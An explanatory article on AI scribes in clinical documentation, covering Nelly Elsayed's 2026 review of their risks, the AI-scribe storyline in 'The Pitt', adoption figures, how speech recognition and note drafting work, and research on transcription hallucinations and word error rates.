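# AI speech-to-text in healthcare and the 2026 study calling for stronger oversight

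## What was published in July 2026, and what the tools do

In July 2026 the University of Cincinnati announced a paper about AI scribes, software that listens to a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Nelly Elsayed, an associate professor in the university's School of Information Technology, published *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*. She argues that clinics and hospitals have adopted these tools faster than anyone has evaluated their risks or settled how to govern them. She based the paper on existing research, ethical guidance and regulation, and ran no experiments.

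The idea came from a visit to her own doctor, she explains in the University of Cincinnati's announcement, *Is speech-to-text AI really reliable?* The doctor told her that software would record and transcribe their conversation. She wondered whether it would take down exactly what she said, or whether a relative's voice or a nurse talking outside the room would cause errors. Nobody had told her where the recording would go, how it would be secured or who could open it.

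The university's announcement lists five risks from the paper. Patients are not consistently told about the software or asked for consent. The software is less accurate for people with accents or speech disorders, and background noise in the clinic also lowers its accuracy. Mistakes reach the record when nobody reviews the text. It is also unclear who is responsible for an error, the clinician or the software's vendor (the company that supplies the scribe and usually processes the recordings). In the same announcement, Elsayed also calls the tools "great for doctors" because they reduce typing and leave more time face to face with the patient.

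### The storyline in "The Pitt"

The university's announcement begins with "The Pitt", the HBO Max drama in which many people first saw an AI scribe at work. It is set in the emergency department of a fictional Pittsburgh hospital. In season two, which began on 8 January 2026 and takes place on the Fourth of July that year, a new senior doctor, Baran Al-Hashimi, wants the staff to use an AI scribe. Dr Robby, whom she will replace while he is away for three months, is sceptical.

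In episode two, shown on 15 January, she examines a patient in front of the staff while an app on her phone listens. She assures them that the app is "protected, confidential" and that nothing stays on the phone. The finished chart appears at once. She tells them studies show that doctors can spend 80% less time writing up charts, but almost immediately Dr Whitaker notices a wrong medication in the text. "Generative AI is 98% accurate at present," she answers, and adds that they must always proofread.

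Comic Book Club's *Okay, What Is 'The Pitt' Trying To Say About AI?* includes all of that dialogue but does not name the drug. According to CinemaBlend's *The Pitt Keeps Teasing New AI Technology*, the draft lists Risperdal, an antipsychotic, for a patient who takes Restoril to help her sleep. The University of Cincinnati repeats the 80% line and the misheard medication but leaves out the 98% figure. Al-Hashimi credits the 80% figure to unnamed studies, though measured time savings are much smaller, and gives no source for the 98% figure.

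The errors get worse in episode six, shown on 12 February. Dr Trinity Santos, a second-year resident who has fallen behind on her charts, has been using the tool. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The Pitt has a sharp take on AI*, grants that it gets most of her dictation right. Then a furious doctor from another department, whom Pulliam-Moore describes as a surgeon, comes down to complain about glaring errors in the charts. Penn LDI (2026), a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania whose fellows commented on the season, reports that the software had invented a history of appendicitis and listed incorrect medications, and that the patient narrowly escaped harm. The software also confuses "urology" with "neurology", though neither source mentions this. Al-Hashimi defends the tool by arguing that a 2% error rate is still better than dictation.

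The producers had consulted an expert before writing any of this. At a press conference that Comic Book Club attended, Noah Wyle, who plays Robby, said that the technology lets a doctor look the patient in the eye, and that it is "pretty accurate" but not totally accurate. His fellow producer John Wells was more worried about how the time it saves would be used. Doctors might spend it with their patients, or their employers might expect them to see more patients.

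### Why clinicians write notes, and what a scribe changes

The next doctor to see a patient uses the clinical note to learn what the last one found and decided. Nurses, pharmacists and specialists work from the same note, billing is based on it, and in a dispute it becomes evidence of what took place. Elsayed lists much the same uses. The note goes into the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's care, where it may stay in use for years. A wrong drug name therefore matters more in a note than in the minutes of a meeting.

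Writing notes takes up a large part of a doctor's day. According to the literature review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, primary care physicians in the United States spend nearly 6 hours of an 11.4-hour working day in the electronic health record. One to two of those hours come in the evening after clinic, which doctors call "pajama time". Across outpatient care, physicians spend about a quarter of the day with patients and more than half on the record. The review links this workload to burnout and doctors' intentions to quit.

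Dictation is an older remedy than the AI scribe, and the two are easy to confuse because both begin with a microphone. A doctor who dictates decides what mattered in the visit, puts it in order and speaks it in clinical language, and a program such as Dragon Medical types what she says. Any word the program gets wrong appears in a sentence she composed a moment earlier. Dictation is still common, and over 90% of US hospitals planned to expand their use of voice recognition for notes, according to the same review.

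An AI scribe records an ordinary conversation between doctor and patient and writes a note from it. The patient may mention chest pain only after talking about parking and grandchildren, so the software has to sort the relevant from the irrelevant, which the doctor does when dictating. According to Durham University, a paper by three medical humanities scholars argues that this kind of scribe works more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer, because it selects, filters and rewords. Whether or not that comparison fully holds, a scribe's note, unlike a stenographer's record, can be wrong about what was important as well as about what was said.

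"The Pitt" conflates AI scribes with dictation. In episode two, Al-Hashimi demonstrates an AI scribe that listens to an examination. Pulliam-Moore describes what Santos does later as dictation.

The vocabulary is not settled either. "Ambient scribe" and "ambient voice technology", the usual term in the UK's National Health Service, both mean the same thing as AI scribe. Elsayed uses "speech-to-text", which in everyday use means only turning sound into words, to cover the drafting that follows as well. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) defines AI scribes as tools that combine speech recognition, language processing and large language models to generate notes from conversations between clinicians and patients, which fits the current products well.

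### From the microphone to the signed note

The steps have followed the same order for some years. Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden*, described a system that would record the audio, convert it to a transcript, divide the transcript by topic, pick out the medical concepts and write a summary. They treated each step as a separate hard problem. In the tools that Elsayed describes, language-processing software and a large language model (an AI model trained on text) handle the steps after transcription.

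Suppose the patient from episode two says that she takes Restoril but still wakes at three in the morning.

A microphone, perhaps the one in the doctor's phone, records the patient, the doctor, anyone else who is talking and any machines that are running.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, and a process called diarization marks who said what, producing a transcript. Engineers usually score this step by its word error rate, the number of words the software substituted, dropped or inserted divided by the number of words spoken. Transcribing "Restoril" as "Risperdal" counts as one substitution, the same as writing "a" for "the".

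The large language model drafts the note from the transcript. It leaves out small talk, groups remarks from different parts of the visit under headings, and rewords them in medical terms, so the patient's sentence might become an entry for insomnia with early waking and a line in the medication list. Two terms for errors recur throughout the research. A hallucination is content with no basis in what anyone said, such as the invented appendicitis in episode six. An omission is clinically relevant information that someone mentioned during the visit but that is missing from the note.

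The clinician reads, corrects and approves the draft. Requiring a person to do this before the text takes effect is called keeping a "human in the loop". Elsayed stresses this safeguard most, and she wants the reviewer to check the entire text, not only its opening lines. Its known weakness is automation complacency, the habit of checking a machine's output less carefully because it is usually right.

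When the clinician approves the draft note, it becomes the signed note and goes into the electronic health record under the clinician's name. The next doctor will read "Risperdal" there without having heard the patient. The signed note also won't show where the error came in. Speech recognition could have confused Restoril with Risperdal because they sound alike, or a language model could have put the wrong drug into a draft made from a correct transcript.

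A scribe in this basic form does nothing beyond writing the note. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, quotes its research scientist Vincent Liu as saying that the software its doctors use makes no decisions or recommendations about care.

### How many clinicians use them

The largest widely cited count comes from The Permanente Medical Group, which employs Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Northern California. It often appears as 2.5 million visits in a year. The American Medical Association's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (2025) reports more than 2.5 million patient encounters in one year and credits the figure to the group's analysis in the journal *NEJM Catalyst*. Kaiser Permanente also presented the result as a one-year review.

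According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save 16K documentation hours at Permanente Medical Group*, 7,260 physicians recorded 2,576,627 encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. Spread evenly over the full span of up to 15 months, that is a little over 2 million encounters a year.

Use varied widely around the average of about 355 visits per physician. Nearly 3,500 doctors used the scribe in at least 100 visits each, but more than half of those who tried it used it in fewer. These figures imply that the doctors with 100 or more visits accounted for at least 85% of the total. Becker's Hospital Review adds that use was most likely in mental health, emergency medicine and primary care, and least likely in infectious disease, obstetrics and gynaecology, and urology, so Al-Hashimi's emergency department is a realistic setting for a scribe in that respect.

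Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a ten-week pilot in early 2024, after which the organisation deployed the system across all eight of its regions and about 600 medical offices.

Estimates of scribe use in the United Kingdom conflict. When the University of Edinburgh announced a review of research on scribes on 31 August 2026, it said that about 40% of the country's general practitioners (GPs) had reported using them. The university did not cite a survey for that figure. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs, conducted through the website Doctors.net.uk. In that survey, 14% were using a scribe, 39% intended to adopt one soon, and 46% had no plans to.

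Both figures could be right. Use could have grown a lot in a year, since so many GPs planned to take up the product, and "have used" includes people who tried a scribe once and gave it up, whom a count of current users leaves out. The 14% is more reliable because its sample and question are known, unlike those behind the 40%, though it is probably now too low.

More than one in four UK GPs use AI at work, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. This figure sometimes appears beside the other two, but it covers AI of any kind, and scribes are only one of several uses.

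GPs also get their tools in different ways. The survey in *How are GPs using AI?*, from the British health policy charity Nuffield Trust, separates GPs whose practice chose the software from those who obtained it themselves. In these groups, 69% and 70% respectively worry about clinical errors, compared with 83% of GPs who use no AI. For patient privacy and data security, the figure is 69% in both groups and 82% among non-users.

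## How the study was done, what it warns of and what it proposes

Elsayed calls her method a structured narrative synthesis. She collected published work from several fields, looked for recurring problems, grouped them into themes and used the themes to build a framework for governing the tools. She describes each step in a revised preprint with the same title as the journal article.

She searched five databases: PubMed/MEDLINE, which covers medicine; IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library, which cover engineering and computing; and Scopus and ScienceDirect, which span the sciences. She added policy sources, including guidance on HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and documents on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Her search covered 1 January 2015 to 31 December 2025, and she last updated it in January 2026. She chose 2015 because speech recognition based on deep learning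 (large neural networks trained on recorded speech) was maturing and beginning to reach clinics by then. She also followed citations from the works she found to older and newer papers.

Elsayed included sources on the clinical use of speech-to-text, speech recognition among varied speakers or in real conditions, workflow, ethics and consent, or regulation and governance. She left out consumer voice assistants, dictation outside medicine and technical work unrelated to clinical notes. She then coded the remaining sources by hand, labelling each passage with the risk or gap it describes and sorting the labels into groups.

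Elsayed asked three research questions. The first was what clinics tell patients about the software, how they obtain consent, and what patients understand as a result. The second was how clinic noise and differences in speech affect the software's reliability, and what that means for the safety of the notes. The third was what privacy and accountability problems the recordings create, and what could reduce them.

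Elsayed states that her paper is not a systematic review. A systematic review aims to find every relevant study and normally reports how many records the reviewers screened and how many they kept, so that others can repeat the search. Elsayed gives neither number. By comparison, the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* gives a count of 27 articles for the review it announces. Elsayed's reference list has 63 entries, but it includes works she cites for background, so it is not a count of included sources.

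She is the sole author and mentions no second reader who might have sorted the same passages differently. This is normal for a conceptual paper, but it means readers cannot tell from the paper whether she left out studies with contrary findings. She did not test any products, observe any clinics or interview any patients. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* covers many of the same problems but is a netnographic study, meaning one based on what people write online.

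Elsayed declares no competing interests and no specific grant for the work. She used ChatGPT, Gemini, Google Scholar Lab and Grammarly to help refine and organise the manuscript, and says she checked all the content herself.

### The five themes

The university's announcement lists the same five risks as the paper's abstract, but they differ from the five themes Elsayed identified through coding. The list splits one theme, the software's varying accuracy, into two risks, one for accented or disordered speech and one for background noise. It has no separate entry for privacy and data governance, which is a separate theme in the paper and part of its title.

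She argues that conditions in a clinic make transcripts less accurate for everyone, and that the effect is worse when the patient has an accent, switches between languages, stutters or has dysarthria, which is slurred speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. Ventilation, alarms, conversations in the corridor and echoes from hard walls all add noise, and the microphone may be too far from the patient or face the wrong way.

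Her second theme is workflow, where time pressure and automation complacency let errors into the record. Clinicians often copy text from old notes into new ones, which can spread those errors. For example, a wrong drug name in a March note can reappear in June, even if nobody mentioned the drug at the June visit.

The third theme is consent. According to Elsayed, many clinics tell patients only that recording "assists documentation", without explaining where the vendor processes the audio, how long it is kept, who else can open it or whether it will be used to train future models. Some patients also cannot easily refuse without affecting the visit.

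Privacy is the next concern. People tell doctors about money, family trouble and their mental health, so a recording contains much more than medical facts. A voice can also identify the speaker even after someone has removed the name from the file, and background sounds make that easier.

The last theme is accountability. The clinician is legally responsible for what the note says, while the vendor controls the software's design, its updates and the handling of data. When something goes wrong, the clinician may have no way to find out why.

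These are plausible accounts of how harm could happen, but Elsayed doesn't quantify them. The lack of figures is clearest for consent. Her first research question is what practices are in use, and answering it would require a survey of clinics or a count of consent forms. The phrase "in many clinical settings" could mean most clinics or a sizeable minority.

### What the evidence can support

Elsayed posted an earlier version in January 2026, under a title beginning "Unseen Risks". It gave figures for how much disordered speech and microphone position increase errors, and for how much time the tools save. She later dropped all of these figures, so anyone quoting them is quoting the January version. In the revision, she writes that distance and microphone orientation "can materially reduce" accuracy, and that accuracy falls "substantially" for atypical speech.

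Dropping the time figure was sensible, because results vary between studies and quoting only one would mislead readers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of recent work, includes one study in which the time needed to write a consultation note fell from about 16 minutes to 1, and another in which the time for emergency documentation fell from 20 minutes to 14.

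Many citation numbers in the revised preprint point to the wrong entries in the reference list, which makes its claims hard to trace to their sources. The numbers given for new randomised evaluations of scribes point to a review of telehealth privacy in aged care and a 2019 paper on speech recognition for people with speech disorders. No title in the list describes a randomised trial of a scribe. The number given for automation complacency points to a review of privacy in health cloud computing, although the last item on the list, a systematic review of automation bias, would fit. The list appears to be left over from an earlier draft. These clerical errors don't make any of her claims false, but they leave readers to judge the list as a whole rather than claim by claim.

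Only five of the 63 titles on the list mention AI scribes or ambient documentation. Many of the others concern speech recognition in general, dictation, health privacy or medical ethics. Eleven entries date from before 2015, which her method allows because she followed citations backwards.

One of the oldest is Aurora, a framework from 2000 for testing speech recognition in noise. *Evaluation of SPLICE* (Droppo and Deng, 2002) describes two Aurora tasks it used, in which people say strings of digits in five European languages, with artificial noise in one task and real noise in the other. Engineers could use these tasks to compare noise-removal methods, but the tasks cannot show how often an AI scribe in 2026 gets a drug name wrong while a patient, her daughter and a nurse are all talking.

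The list also includes a 2021 *JAMA Dermatology* review of bias and missing information in AI data sets. The review reasonably supports the general point that developers often fail to report whom their data represent, but it isn't directly relevant to how software handles a stutter. Some entries are more relevant, such as a 2008 study of noise and speech recognition in anaesthesia, though that software is long out of date.

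Older evidence can still be correct. In a recent test of dental transcription, described in Dental Tribune's *Study highlights potential and risks of AI tools in dental record keeping*, background noise worsened every system's results, but the speaker's accent had only a minor link with errors. At least for dental dictation, the test supports Elsayed's warning about noise and gives little support to her warning about accents. Her synthesis cannot show which is the larger problem in an ordinary clinic.

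The publicity made the paper sound more like an experiment than it was. The University of Cincinnati writes that Elsayed found the five risks "in examining the data", but she states that she generated and analysed no datasets. The university also makes a stronger claim than she does in the paper when it writes that models without training on particular accents and speech disorders "cannot be reliable in real life". Healthcare in Europe's *AI scribes in clinical settings*, which ran the announcement on 17 July 2026, introduced it more carefully, writing that the paper "points out" five risks.

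A synthesis can establish that researchers in several fields keep raising the same concern and that the concern makes sense, but not how often the harm occurs or how bad it is. The wording "Study finds that clinicians miss errors in AI notes" would lead most readers to think that someone had watched clinicians at work and counted the errors. Elsayed's abstract blurs this distinction a little by beginning its results with "Findings show".

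The first limit she names is that her analysis is conceptual and doesn't evaluate any actual deployment. The second is that performance and risk can differ a great deal between vendors, technologies and ways of introducing the software, and she wants future work to compare them. The second limit matters more to a hospital choosing a product, because the paper doesn't show whether the scribe it is considering is a good one.

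She also does not want hospitals to give up the tools. In the paper she accepts reports of less after-hours charting and a better experience for clinicians, and writes that the systems have "transformative potential". She told the university that she hopes her work will help the benefits far outweigh the risks.

### Six layers of control

Elsayed's main proposal is a six-layer framework, which she derived from the themes. She calls it socio-technical, meaning it treats the technology and the people and rules around it as one system. Each layer has its own typical failures and controls.

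| Layer | What goes wrong | What Elsayed proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure | Noise, badly placed microphones and unfamiliar speech cause errors | Test the software in the clinic's own rooms and on its own vocabulary; test it with different accents and speech disorders; keep watching for errors in drug names and in negation ("no chest pain") |
| Human interaction and workflow | Hurried clinicians miss the errors | Set a minimum review before signing; train clinicians on common errors; make errors quick to report |
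| Ethics, transparency and patient autonomy | Patients do not know what happens to the recording, and some groups get worse notes | Use a standard explanation; ask for explicit consent; let patients refuse without penalty; offer a human scribe or manual notes where the software is unreliable |
| Organisational governance | Nobody measures the problem or owns it | Write data handling, audit rights and incident response into the vendor's contract; list who is responsible for what; set up an oversight committee that includes patient advocates |
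| Legal and regulatory compliance | General privacy rules leave live recording and AI summaries unclear | Turn the rules into working procedures; limit how long anyone keeps the raw audio |
| Sociocultural trust | Patients who lose trust hold things back | Trust depends on openness, reliability and good governance, so the controls above serve it too |

The misheard drug in "The Pitt", Restoril written down as the antipsychotic Risperdal, shows how the layers should work together.

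The error begins in the technical layer. A monitor is beeping, the doctor's phone is in a pocket and the patient speaks quietly. A clinic might have discovered that the scribe confuses similar drug names before any patient was involved if it had tested a list of them in that room. Testing on the vendor's clean recordings would probably have missed the problem.

The note then goes to the doctor, who has eleven more to finish. Elsayed's minimum review covers the medication list, the problem list, the plan and the important negatives. A doctor who follows it has a good chance of noticing a listed antipsychotic that nobody discussed. Elsayed gave the university a stricter standard, which was to check the whole text.

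In the ethical layer, a patient who has been told that software is writing her note has a reason to read it and to ask about a drug she has never taken. This layer also covers equity, because if the scribe makes this mistake more often with patients who have slurred speech, their records will be worse as a group even though each error looks like an accident. Elsayed wants the clinic to offer these patients a human scribe or to write their notes by hand.

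If a doctor corrects an error but has no easy way to report it, the correction stays in one chart, and a colleague could run into the same error the following week. The organisational layer is meant to connect such cases. One person collects reports, another presses the vendor for a fix, and the contract gives the hospital the right to audit. Elsayed calls the list of these duties an accountability matrix.

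In the legal layer, Elsayed wants organisations to limit how long they keep raw audio, for good privacy reasons. This can conflict with investigating errors, because the note does not show which step went wrong and an investigator needs the recording. If the clinic has already deleted it, the cause stays unknown. The framework does not specify a retention period, so a hospital has to choose one long enough to investigate errors and short enough to protect patients.

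Finally, suppose nobody catches the error and the patient finds an antipsychotic in her record months later. She may say less at her next visit, which would make the notes less complete however well the software works. Elsayed describes the layers as coupled in both directions because bad transcription damages trust, which in turn leads to worse documentation.

Elsayed states that the order of the layers implies no ranking by importance. That is reasonable in theory, but it doesn't help a clinic that can afford only two of the controls this year decide which to choose. In the Restoril case, a mandatory check of the medication list might do more than an oversight committee and cost far less, though it would take a trial to find out.

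She proposes a six-step roadmap for putting the framework into practice. An organisation assesses its readiness, evaluates products and buys one through a structured process, runs a pilot, trains its clinicians, extends the tool in phases, and then keeps monitoring and improving it. Careful hospitals already follow similar steps in other software projects. A hurried buyer is most likely to skip the local evaluation before purchase and the monitoring afterwards, which are the steps that would reveal an error like this. In the university's announcement, Elsayed adds that the developer should give doctors guidelines on proper and improper uses of the tool and on its likely pitfalls.

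Elsayed justifies the framework by writing that no unified socio-technical framework exists to guide how these tools are implemented, audited and explained to patients. Other frameworks do cover parts of this work. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* combines human ratings, automated metrics, simulated visits and large language models that act as evaluators to assess a scribe's performance. Her claim to have filled a gap holds up if the emphasis is on "unified", since she covers consent, contracts and legal duties in the same framework as accuracy. She is much less specific about how to test a scribe.

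### An earlier warning

Other researchers had made Elsayed's central argument about ten months before the university's announcement. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) wrote in *Beyond human ears*, a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, that adoption had outpaced "validation, transparency, and regulatory oversight". Elsayed lists the commentary among her references. Like her, they generated no data. The headline of Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn* describes their article accurately.

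Parts of the warning appeared as early as 2018, when *The digital scribe* described the risk that clinicians would accept completed documents without checking them. It also explained that recorded visits are hard to anonymise because people name relatives, carers and other doctors throughout the conversation.

Topaz and colleagues begin with errors in the finished note. An AI scribe can invent an examination, leave out a symptom, misunderstand a remark or credit the patient's words to the clinician. Topaz gave an example of a misunderstanding in an interview with *Medical Economics* (Shryock, 2025, *Are AI scribes safe?*). A patient says she has stopped taking a drug, and the note records it as a new prescription. The speech recognition may have got every word right, in which case better microphones and a quieter room would not have helped.

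They also describe cases in which older speech recognition software harmed patients. In one, the text read "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another, a mistake about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site. These cases show that a small error in a record can do serious damage, but they involved dictation and don't show how often AI scribes cause similar harm.

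The commentary has weaknesses too. Topaz and colleagues say that about 30% of American physician practices use AI scribes, citing the Permanente Medical Group's analysis of 2.5 million uses, but a report from one medical group is an odd source for a national share. They also give 1–3% as the overall error rate of AI scribes, compared with 7–11% for dictation software, and later give the same range as the rate of hallucinations alone. If hallucinations alone account for 1–3%, the overall rate has to be higher, which makes the comparison with dictation much weaker.

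Their most useful point is that human notes are incomplete too. In a pilot study of home healthcare, about half of the patient problems that nurses and patients discussed were missing from the record, as were 21% of the interventions. An AI scribe that captured everything could close that gap, or it could give the next reader too much detail. A scribe that filters by rules nobody can inspect might leave the same things out. A fair test would compare the software with clinicians' own notes rather than with a perfect record.

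Elsayed says more about the sound itself than Topaz and colleagues do in their commentary. She covers echo, microphone placement and speech disorders, while they concentrate on race, accent and limited English. She also turns general demands into tasks that hospital staff could carry out, such as checking the medication list before signing. She proposes a written list of who monitors, who corrects and who tells the patient, where Topaz and colleagues ask for "clear error attribution processes".

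She says less about errors that arise after transcription. Her analysis of reliability covers noise and speakers, although her definition of speech-to-text includes a language model drafting the note. The invented appendicitis in "The Pitt" would fit the first category in Topaz's list, but in her framework it comes under general monitoring and review.

The two papers also differ on who should act first. Topaz and colleagues want independent validation before widespread use, compulsory disclosure of error rates by vendors, and clear guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. In the interview with Shryock, Topaz said hallucination rates for medications, allergies and diagnoses should be near zero before wide adoption, a condition no hospital could meet by itself. By contrast, most of Elsayed's controls are the responsibility of the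 organisation that buys the software.

A large health system may have the staff to test a scribe in each of its rooms and convene a committee of lawyers, engineers and patient advocates, but a practice with four doctors is unlikely to do either. Topaz advised small practices to compare the notes in a varied sample of charts with what people actually said, and to ask patients whether the notes match the visit. Before buying, they should ask the vendor for its hallucination and omission rates and find out whether anyone outside the company has checked them.

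## Recording and speech recognition

A microphone converts the pressure changes of a voice into an electrical signal, and the phone or computer measures that signal thousands of times a second. Speech recognition usually works with 16,000 measurements a second, so a fifteen-minute visit becomes about 14 million numbers.

The software cuts this list into short, overlapping slices. In Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, each slice lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, the software calculates the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands (128 in newer versions). Placed side by side, the slices form a picture of the sound, with time running from left to right and pitch from bottom to top. A vowel appears as a few dark stripes and an "s" as a smudge near the top. Noise from a ventilation fan appears as grey over part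 of the picture and can hide the quiet consonants that distinguish one drug name from another.

A neural network, which engineers have trained on recordings paired with transcripts, then turns the picture into words. In Whisper and similar models, one part of the network (the encoder) summarises the sound and another (the decoder) writes the text, one word or word fragment at a time. At each step the decoder gives every item in its vocabulary a probability, and the software usually takes the likeliest. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

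P(w₁ … wₙ | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, sound)

Each w is a word, and the vertical bar means "given". Every word therefore depends on the sound and on the words already written. This lets the software choose correctly between "their" and "there", which sound the same.

A transcript also has to show who was speaking. In diarization, software computes a numerical profile of the voice in each short stretch of audio, groups the stretches with similar profiles, and labels the groups as speaker one, speaker two and so on. It then matches the labels to the words by their timing. If a patient's daughter says "I had a stroke at fifty" and the software groups her voice with her mother's, the transcript will attribute the stroke to the mother, even though every word is correct.

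Short replies are difficult to record and to recognize. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that speech recognition often omits or mistranscribes "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can mean yes and no in a consultation.

### Wrong words that read well

The decoder usually picks a word by its sound when the audio is clear. If the audio is unclear or the word was rare in the training recordings, the decoder relies more on the surrounding words and tends to pick a common word that fits the sentence. Drug names are especially likely to be replaced this way because few people say them outside a clinic or pharmacy.

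Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe two errors their scribe made in the cardiology department of the OLVG hospital in Amsterdam. It turned pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". It also turned nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". The drug's last syllable, "lol", is Dutch for "fun". Hardly anyone says "patient reports" aloud in a consultation, so speech recognition probably broke up the drug name and the language model then made a clinical-sounding sentence out of the pieces.

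Meijer and de Jong found that the scribe sometimes recorded medication perfectly and sometimes got it plainly wrong, but they did not count the errors. A reader can notice that plant care doesn't belong in a medication list, but Risperdal in place of Restoril, the error in "The Pitt", is harder to spot because both are real drugs.

### Text where nobody spoke

The decoder has no word for silence, so when nobody is speaking, it should immediately produce the marker that ends the transcript. If any word gets a higher probability than that marker, the decoder starts writing text instead. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder defaults to behaving like a language model and writes fluent text.

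Whisper's decoder often contains the information needed to stop producing text when there is no speech. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the decoder's internal state, and it separated speech from other sound almost perfectly on their test clips. The end marker's score also differed between speech and other sound, but on clips without speech it often stayed below the score of the most likely word.

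*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made this fault widely known. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through Whisper, and 187 of the transcripts (1.4%) contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% for the others. Segments with longer pauses were more likely to go wrong. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for instance because they described violence or gave someone an invented illness. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, gives an example in which the transcript of a speaker's account of a viral illness goes on to mention taking "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

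Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 still produced invented text. None of the segments produced invented text in rival services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and the team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at that time.

Whisper's hallucinations mattered to clinics because some AI scribes used the model. Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI’s transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said* puts its use at about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems. Mei and colleagues attribute that figure to a single Whisper-based scribe, Nabla. OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that it was continually working to reduce hallucinations.

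Newer models, including some from companies other than OpenAI, still invent text when there is no speech. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3, which was still the most downloaded open model of its kind in September 2026, on 42 speech-free clips of room noise. It wrote words for 61.9% of them, and for 97% of 600 music clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recent recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. General AI models that accept sound can make the same mistake. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), a recording had no intelligible speech, but GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about tuition fees and Gemini-2.5-Flash produced "She asked if I had seen the movie."

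These rates are not comparable with the 1.4% from 2023, because Koenecke and colleagues used segments in which someone was talking, whereas the later tests use sound with no speech. A medical visit includes both speech and periods without it, such as the half minute when a doctor listens to a patient's lungs.

Developers can reduce the fault by putting a voice activity detector, a separate program that looks for speech, in front of the recogniser. Borodin and colleagues found that a small version of Whisper wrote words for 96% of speech-free clips, and that a good detector cut this to 1.3% while rejecting no more than a tenth of the clips that contained speech. Developers can also delete stock phrases from the transcript, using a list like the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). That would work for "Thank you for watching", which patients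 rarely say, but a list can't safely include "I take metformin" because a patient might really say it.

Retraining addresses the cause more directly. Zolkepli trained Whisper on sound without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips (one in 42) and recognised more of the phrases than before when they were actually spoken. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the recordings without a voice in a harder collection of real recordings, chosen because they had already made a model fail.

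Training only on speech-free sound caused an earlier model of this kind to miss much real speech. The model produced less text than the original Whisper when no one was speaking, but it recovered only 41% of phrases that were in the audio, down from 70%. It also dropped 58% of the clips in which a speaker repeated a word, so a patient's answer of "no, no, no" could be missing from the transcript.

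*NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically to avoid inventing text did so at a rate of 0.002% on recordings of Mandarin speech. A hospital cannot assume that its scribe invents text, or that it has been trained not to, because this depends on the vendor's choice of recogniser and the software around it.

### What "98% accurate" could mean

The word error rate is a simple fraction:

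word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. If the software gets 18 words wrong, drops 8 and adds 4 during a 1,500-word visit, it makes 30 errors. The error rate is 30 / 1,500, or 2%, which most people would call 98% accurate.

A transcript with 30 errors and a word error rate of 2% is practically perfect if all the errors are in words like "um" and "the", but the rate is the same if one of them changes the drug Restoril to Risperdal. If the patient mentioned six drugs, once each, one wrong name is an error rate of 17% for the words that matter most. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes measuring this directly, with an error rate restricted to a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury.

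Dr Al-Hashimi does not say what her 98% figure measures. If it is the share of words transcribed correctly, she is describing unusually good conditions. Professional human transcribers get about 6% of words wrong, according to O'Kane and colleagues. In the dental test they cite, the best commercial product had an error rate of 5.4% on records narrated for the test. Another system in that test changed the time a patient was told to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

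Real meetings are much harder to transcribe. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes software for meetings in which specialists discuss patients with breast cancer. On an augmented set of recordings, the commercial product Amazon Transcribe Medical had an average error rate of 36% and captured 59% of the clinical phrases. Its error rate was 100% in each of the three worst of the ten cases. If 36% is a plain average over the ten, the other seven averaged about 9%, so the product worked tolerably in most cases.

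| What people were saying | System | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
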